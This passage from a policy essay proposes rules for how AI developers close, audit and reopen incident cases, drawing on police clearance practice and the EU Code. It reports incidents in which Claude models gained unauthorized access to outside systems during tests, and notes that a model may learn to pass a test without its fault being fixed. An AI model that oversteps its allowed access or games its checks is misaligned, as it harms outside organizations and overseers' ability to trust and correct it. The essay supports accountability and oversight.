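| Reopening when something changes | English police practice for unsolved crimes, extended here to AI |
| Published counts by status and reason | English police practice |
| An outside auditor who samples case files | Inference from police inspections and the Austin audit |

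### Existing proposals for follow-up

Sidhu and colleagues want developers to mark each report as initial, follow-up or final. The authority would give the first report a number and later reports would repeat it, so an official could see how the developer's account had changed. Developers would also mark dates and figures as known, estimated or unknown. These labels suit AI incidents because a company may need weeks to work out how many people received a bad answer.

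The proposal is weaker on how a case ends. Sidhu and colleagues note that the "end date" on the European Commission's form could mean the day the developer fixed the system, the day the harm stopped or the day somebody remedied the harm. Their own template defines it as the day the system returned to normal functioning. That day could come long before anyone compensated the two patients in the invented case of the chatbot that doubled the dose of a heart drug.

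Sidhu and colleagues also describe a proposal from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, to record the "remediability" of each harm, meaning how far it can be repaired. They think a developer may find this hard to judge in a first report and suggest leaving it for a later one. The closing report seems the best place for it, because by then the developer has tried to repair the harm.

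Requiring only that a box for "action taken" be filled in would not be enough. When Popchanovska and colleagues used a language model to extract corrective actions from news stories, they told the model to count statements of intent, plans, investigations, apologies and condemnations. That broad definition is reasonable for a survey of how organizations respond, but in a closing rule it would let a developer close a case by apologizing.

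### Separate statuses

Each of the three final statuses needs its own evidence. The file on a remedied case should contain evidence of what caused the incident, what was repaired and that the repair worked. The file on a dismissed case should contain the facts behind the developer's conclusion that no reportable incident took place. Someone independent of the team responsible should decide whether to dismiss the case, as in England and Wales when the police cancel a recorded crime.

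The developer could publish the number of cases in each status but could not combine remedied and unremedied cases into a single closure rate. A journalist could still calculate that rate, but the developer couldn't advertise it as its success rate.

The rule also needs a fixed unit for counting incidents. One workable choice is to count each fault once and publish the number of people it affected beside it. This would stop a developer from counting its remedied incidents by user and its open ones by fault. The number of people has to appear because a fault that hurt two people and one that hurt 10,000 each add one to the total.

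### Evidence for closing without a remedy

A detective under pressure can tick "yes" four times on Austin's form. An AI developer should therefore have to attach evidence for each answer.

| Test | Evidence that could pass | What would not pass |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A test that reproduces the fault, or records of how a user got past a safeguard | "Unexplained model error" |
| Evidence for the remedy | A description of the repair and correction the case needs | "Nothing can be done" |
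| Reach | A list of the affected people, customers or copies, with any gaps marked | A total with no explanation of how the developer reached it |
| Obstacle | A court order or a written refusal | The developer's own decision to withdraw the model |

In the earlier example, one company abroad refuses to replace a faulty downloaded copy of a model. For that copy, the developer could pass all four tests by submitting evidence of the bad training data, the new version's test results, and the company's name and written refusal.

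The developer could still publish a warning that the company's customers might see, and tell the regulator in that country. The closing file should list such steps and include proof that the developer took each one, such as the text of the warning and the date it appeared. If the developer skipped a step, the file should explain why it wasn't possible.

A developer that kept no records shouldn't be able to close a case because they are missing, since it created that obstacle itself. The third draft of the EU Code, quoted in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, asked companies for the chain of events behind a serious incident "as far as it is reconstructable." That is a fair limit on what a report can contain. But the final version of the chapter, which Samwald and colleagues drafted, calls for record-keeping before any incident, because relevant information may already be lost or overwritten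 by the time a company learns of one.

The reason codes could follow the FBI's in form:

| Code | Reason | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Permanent harm | A person died, and the developer has done what it can for the family |
| B | Copies under someone else's control | A company refuses to replace a faulty copy |
| C | Identified person beyond legal reach | A foreign government protects a known hacker |
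| D | Legal prohibition | A court bars the developer from taking a necessary step |
| E | Affected person declines help | A victim refuses compensation in writing |

"Model withdrawn" and "user banned" are not on the list because the developer chooses both. Unanswered emails would not satisfy code E, just as officers in England and Wales can't use code 16 merely because a victim doesn't reply. A developer that used code C would still have to strengthen the safeguard that the hacker got past.

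### Approval and refusal

The team that built or ran the system should not have the final say on closing its own case. The company could give that decision to a reviewer who reports to a different manager and whose pay doesn't depend on the number of cases closed. The reviewer would still work for the company, so this mainly protects against carelessness and pressure within one team.

For serious incidents, the developer would then send the file to the regulator, which could refuse the closure and name the missing step. To keep files from sitting unread, the regulator would have a deadline of, say, 30 days. If it didn't answer by then, the closure would take effect, but the regulator could still reverse it after an audit. This would let a small office concentrate on deaths and other severe harm. An understaffed regulator might let nearly everything through, so it should publish how many closures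 it examined and how many took effect without a reply.

### When a closed case should reopen

A developer may close a case honestly and still turn out to be wrong. The rule should require reopening the case if new victims appear, the fault recurs in a successor system, a banned user returns, or a remedy becomes available. The reopened case would keep its original number and count as open again in the published figures.

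Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows why a first search may miss incidents. On July 30, the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but the scan missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the omission in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and found a fourth incident, from January 2026.

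Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Anthropic found no other cases of similar or worse severity. It also notified everyone affected. Nothing suggests that Anthropic had closed the matter in July, but a developer that had would have needed to reopen it. Preparing files for an outsider, METR, was enough to expose the missing incident, even though METR did not find it itself.

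A recurrence may be harder to recognize than a new victim, because the same fault can look different in a new model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traced that summer's incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task. The company had described both in earlier system cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's tests and risks. A log that linked incidents by fault as well as by model would bring up the earlier cases when a fault recurred.

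Under the EU Code's measure on updating safety frameworks, a serious incident or near miss involving a "similar" model can already require a company to reassess its whole framework. A closing rule would apply the same reasoning to individual cases.

### Replacing "if possible" in the EU Code

Under the present text, an incident is resolved once the company has adopted measures to repair the harm "if possible" and to assess and mitigate any related systemic risks. The following wording could replace it:

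> An incident is "remedied" when the Signatory has repaired the harm as far as it can be repaired, corrected the cause, mitigated any related systemic risk, and shown by testing that the correction works. If an obstacle outside the Signatory's control prevents part of this, the Signatory may ask the AI Office to record the incident as "closed without remedy." The request must include evidence of the cause, the remedy needed, the people and systems it must reach, and the obstacle. It must also list the other steps that could reduce the harm or risk, with proof that the Signatory has taken them. Cost alone, the withdrawal of a model and the closing of a user's account are not obstacles outside the Signatory's control. The Signatory must send regular updates until the incident is remedied or the AI Office accepts the request. It must reopen the incident if it learns of new victims, a recurrence,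 a returning user or a new remedy.

"As far as it can be repaired" resembles "if possible," but a company could no longer leave a repair unfinished without giving its reasons. If something outside its control prevented any part of the repair, it would have to identify the obstacle and ask for the other status. A company whose model contributed to a death could help the family and correct the fault, but it would use code A and never list the death itself as remedied.

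The AI Office might be able to make part of this change without amending the Code. Signatories accept that the chapter must be read in accordance with any guidance the Office issues on the AI Act, so the Office could use guidance to explain that withdrawing a model doesn't make repair impossible. Adding a new status that needs the Office's approval would probably require an amendment.

### Recounting the invented log

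Suppose a reviewer applies the four tests to the 27 cases closed without a remedy in the invented log of 100 reports. Three of the 12 cases marked "model withdrawn" pass, as do six of the 15 marked "actor beyond reach." In the other 18, the developer either created the obstacle or never looked for the victims, so the reviewer reopens them.

| Status | Old log | After the review | Share of the 90 incidents after the review |
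|---|---|---|---|
| Remedied | 36 | 36 | 40% |
| Closed without remedy | 27 | 9 | 10% |
| Open | 27 | 45 | 50% |

These percentages exclude the 10 dismissed reports. Previously, the developer could have announced that it had closed 70% of its incidents. Under the rule, the public would see that it had remedied 40% and that half were still open, even though the developer had done the same work. A company that adopted the rule early would look worse than a competitor that hadn't, which is a good reason to impose it on all large developers at once.

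The dismissals need checking too. If an auditor found that two of the 10 were real incidents, the total would rise to 92, with 47 open, and the remedied rate would fall to 39%.

Publishing such counts should not be hard. Anthropic already publishes how many accounts it bans and how many appeals it processes, according to the Future of Life Institute. The public table should also include the age of the open cases, because a count alone would not show whether 45 open incidents date from last month or from three years ago. A regulator may need to combine reasons or years when a category holds only one or two cases, so that nobody can identify a victim.

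### How many files should an auditor read?

An auditor could read every closure that involved a death or serious injury and a random sample of the rest, including dismissals and cases marked as remedied. Even a small sample would catch widespread errors. If one closure in ten is wrong, a random sample of 30 files from a large log has about a 96% chance of including at least one wrongly closed file (1 − 0.9³⁰).

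Measuring the error rate takes more files. State auditors in Austin found 30 failures among 95 clearances. The same result in a random sample of that size would imply a true failure rate between about 22% and 41%. That range is narrow enough to show a serious problem but too wide to rank two companies whose rates are close.

The auditor, not the developer, should choose the files. The developer should keep the log in a form that shows any later changes. Sidhu and colleagues recommend tamper-evident monitoring records for a similar reason.

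### Who should do the auditing?

METR's work at Anthropic is the best available evidence on what an outside reviewer can do. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's argument that its models posed little risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning behavior that conflicts with what their developers intend. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited.

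The three METR researchers read the internal version of the report. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An auditor of incident closures also needs the complete file, because a public summary could easily leave out facts that matter. A developer might state publicly that it notified affected customers, while the file shows that most of the emails bounced.

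Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight, and they worked from the risk report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, though it removed nothing and the conclusions did not change. An auditor whose findings the developer can suppress is a poor safeguard, even if the developer never suppresses any, because the public would not know if it did.

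The terms had improved by November. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it didn't want confidential information to speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers knew what kind of evidence was missing, though they couldn't check the conclusions. A closing rule should give auditors at least the right to make these disclosures.

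By mid-October, Anthropic had also given METR's researchers access to its internal systems similar to an employee's (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants every leading developer to accept embedded evaluators whose work would include reporting incidents. He compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

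Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks the comparison is badly wrong. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that these ties would probably disqualify many METR employees under the independence rules for accountants. He also thinks METR is too small for the job, and points out that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has.

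METR's record partly answers this concern, because it shows that METR doesn't approve everything it receives. In May, METR (2026) publicly concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. But METR still lacks the power of a bank supervisor, which the bank can't dismiss.

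Government institutes could do some of the work, but they may have their own conflicts of interest. After Claude Mythos 5 attacked outside organizations during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, the institute and Anthropic published separate investigations on the same day. Two accounts are better than one, but the institute was investigating an incident it had helped cause by allowing internet access, which was its standard practice at the time.

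The regulator should probably choose the auditor, set its fee and decide when to replace it, with developers paying into a common fund. METR could be one of several organizations on the regulator's list, as long as nobody audits a company where their partner or a close friend works. Illinois's audits from 2028 could test some of this if the state lets auditors open individual case files.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature, because companies don't make standardized claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify, and the science of measuring loss of control is young. A closing file would avoid some of this difficulty, since an auditor needs no new science to check whether a developer wrote to 500 customers. But the difficulty remains for claims that a correction works, because training may simply have taught the model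 to do well on the test. Auditors should therefore expect to be much surer that past harm was repaired than that its cause was corrected.

### The burden on developers and regulators

A popular chatbot may produce thousands of small incidents. If engineers had to document four tests for each one, they would have less time to prevent the next serious incident. Sidhu and colleagues note that wider mandatory reporting can also burden regulators, especially if people have to read every report.

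However, most cases would not need the full procedure, which applies only when a developer wants to close a case without a remedy. In the invented log, that is 27 cases out of 100. If each file took two working days to prepare, the total would be 54 days, about a quarter of one employee's working year. Companies could handle minor cases internally, with a short form and the chance of an audit. The EU Code already states that the detail in reports should be proportionate to the risk and that small companies may need simpler rules.

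This estimate leaves out the cost of finding the cause and the victims, which could be far higher. A developer that takes both tasks seriously would bear much of that cost anyway, but the rule will be expensive for one that wouldn't have investigated. The regulator should be able to agree that a step isn't worth taking, such as spending a month tracing the last few recipients of a harmless wrong answer, but the developer shouldn't make that decision alone.

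### Would companies report fewer incidents?

A company that expects months of questions after every report has a reason not to file. It could interpret "incident" narrowly or discourage staff from looking for problems. The regulator would then have detailed files on a few incidents and be unaware of the rest.

This may be the most serious objection, and the rule can only reduce the problem. Learning from incidents and holding companies accountable often require opposite designs, so Wei and Heim suggest a separate system for each. Developers and their employees could report near misses through a confidential channel meant only for learning, with no closing procedure. Aviation has gone a long way in this direction. The US regulator runs at least eight voluntary programs for different groups of workers, including pilots, flight attendants and technicians.

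Reporting serious incidents would remain compulsory. The regulator should punish concealment and false statements but not a large number of open cases, so that a developer gains nothing by hiding a case it can't yet solve. Users, customers and researchers also need a way to report incidents directly. If they report one that is missing from the developer's log, the auditor can ask why.

### Cases that stay open for years

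Some incidents could stay open indefinitely. If nobody finds out why a model gave a dangerous answer, the case can't pass the cause test, however hard the developer tries. Staff leave, old models disappear, and the list of open cases grows every year. The most careful developer might have the longest list because it looked hardest for incidents.

The rule should therefore let a developer stop active work without closing the case. The developer could mark the case "open, inactive," record what it had tried, and review the case once a year or when new evidence arrived. American police do much the same when they suspend an investigation and leave the crime uncleared. Regular updates to the regulator could also become yearly. Keeping the case open would then take little work, and public counts would still include it as open.

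A growing list of unsolved cases would correctly show that the developer doesn't know what went wrong, though it might look bad. Publishing outcomes by the year the incidents happened, as the Home Office does for crimes, would keep old unsolved cases from hiding progress on new ones.

### Details that could help attackers

A good closing file could do harm if it leaked. It might describe how a user got past a safeguard, list the companies still running a faulty copy of the system, and contain private conversations or medical details. A government office that collected hundreds of these files would be an obvious target for hackers.

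The public needs only the counts and a short description of the most serious cases, not the files. Other developers may need technical warnings. The Future of Life Institute describes an agreement that lets Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, share information about vulnerabilities and threats. It is unclear how they use the agreement. The regulator needs more detail, but it could read the most sensitive material on the developer's premises and keep only its own notes. EU law protects the confidentiality of what companies send to the AI Office.

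Developers that withhold information should have to state whether they are doing so to protect public safety or commercial secrets, because commercial secrecy is the weaker reason. Neither reason justifies hiding that a case ended without a remedy.

### Written admissions in court

If a file records that a safeguard failed, that people were hurt and that the company stopped work without fully repairing the harm, an injured person's lawyer could use it against the company in court. The company's lawyers would see that risk, and the company might respond by having lawyers write every entry or by telling engineers not to look too closely at the cause. The regulator would then receive vaguer files than it would have without the rule.

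The EU Code addresses part of this, because signatories recognize that reporting a serious incident is "not an admission of wrongdoing." That phrase might not bind a court, particularly one in the United States. A law could bar either side from using the closing form itself as proof of fault.

Such protection should cover the company's assessment but not the underlying facts. Conversation records, test results and the dates when the developer learned of the danger should stay available to courts under the ordinary rules. Otherwise a company could shield damaging evidence by attaching it to a closing form, and a bereaved family could lose its best chance of finding out what happened. Companies would still face some legal risk from keeping honest records, but they also face some if they keep none and the same fault hurts someone else, because they can't show that they looked for the cause.
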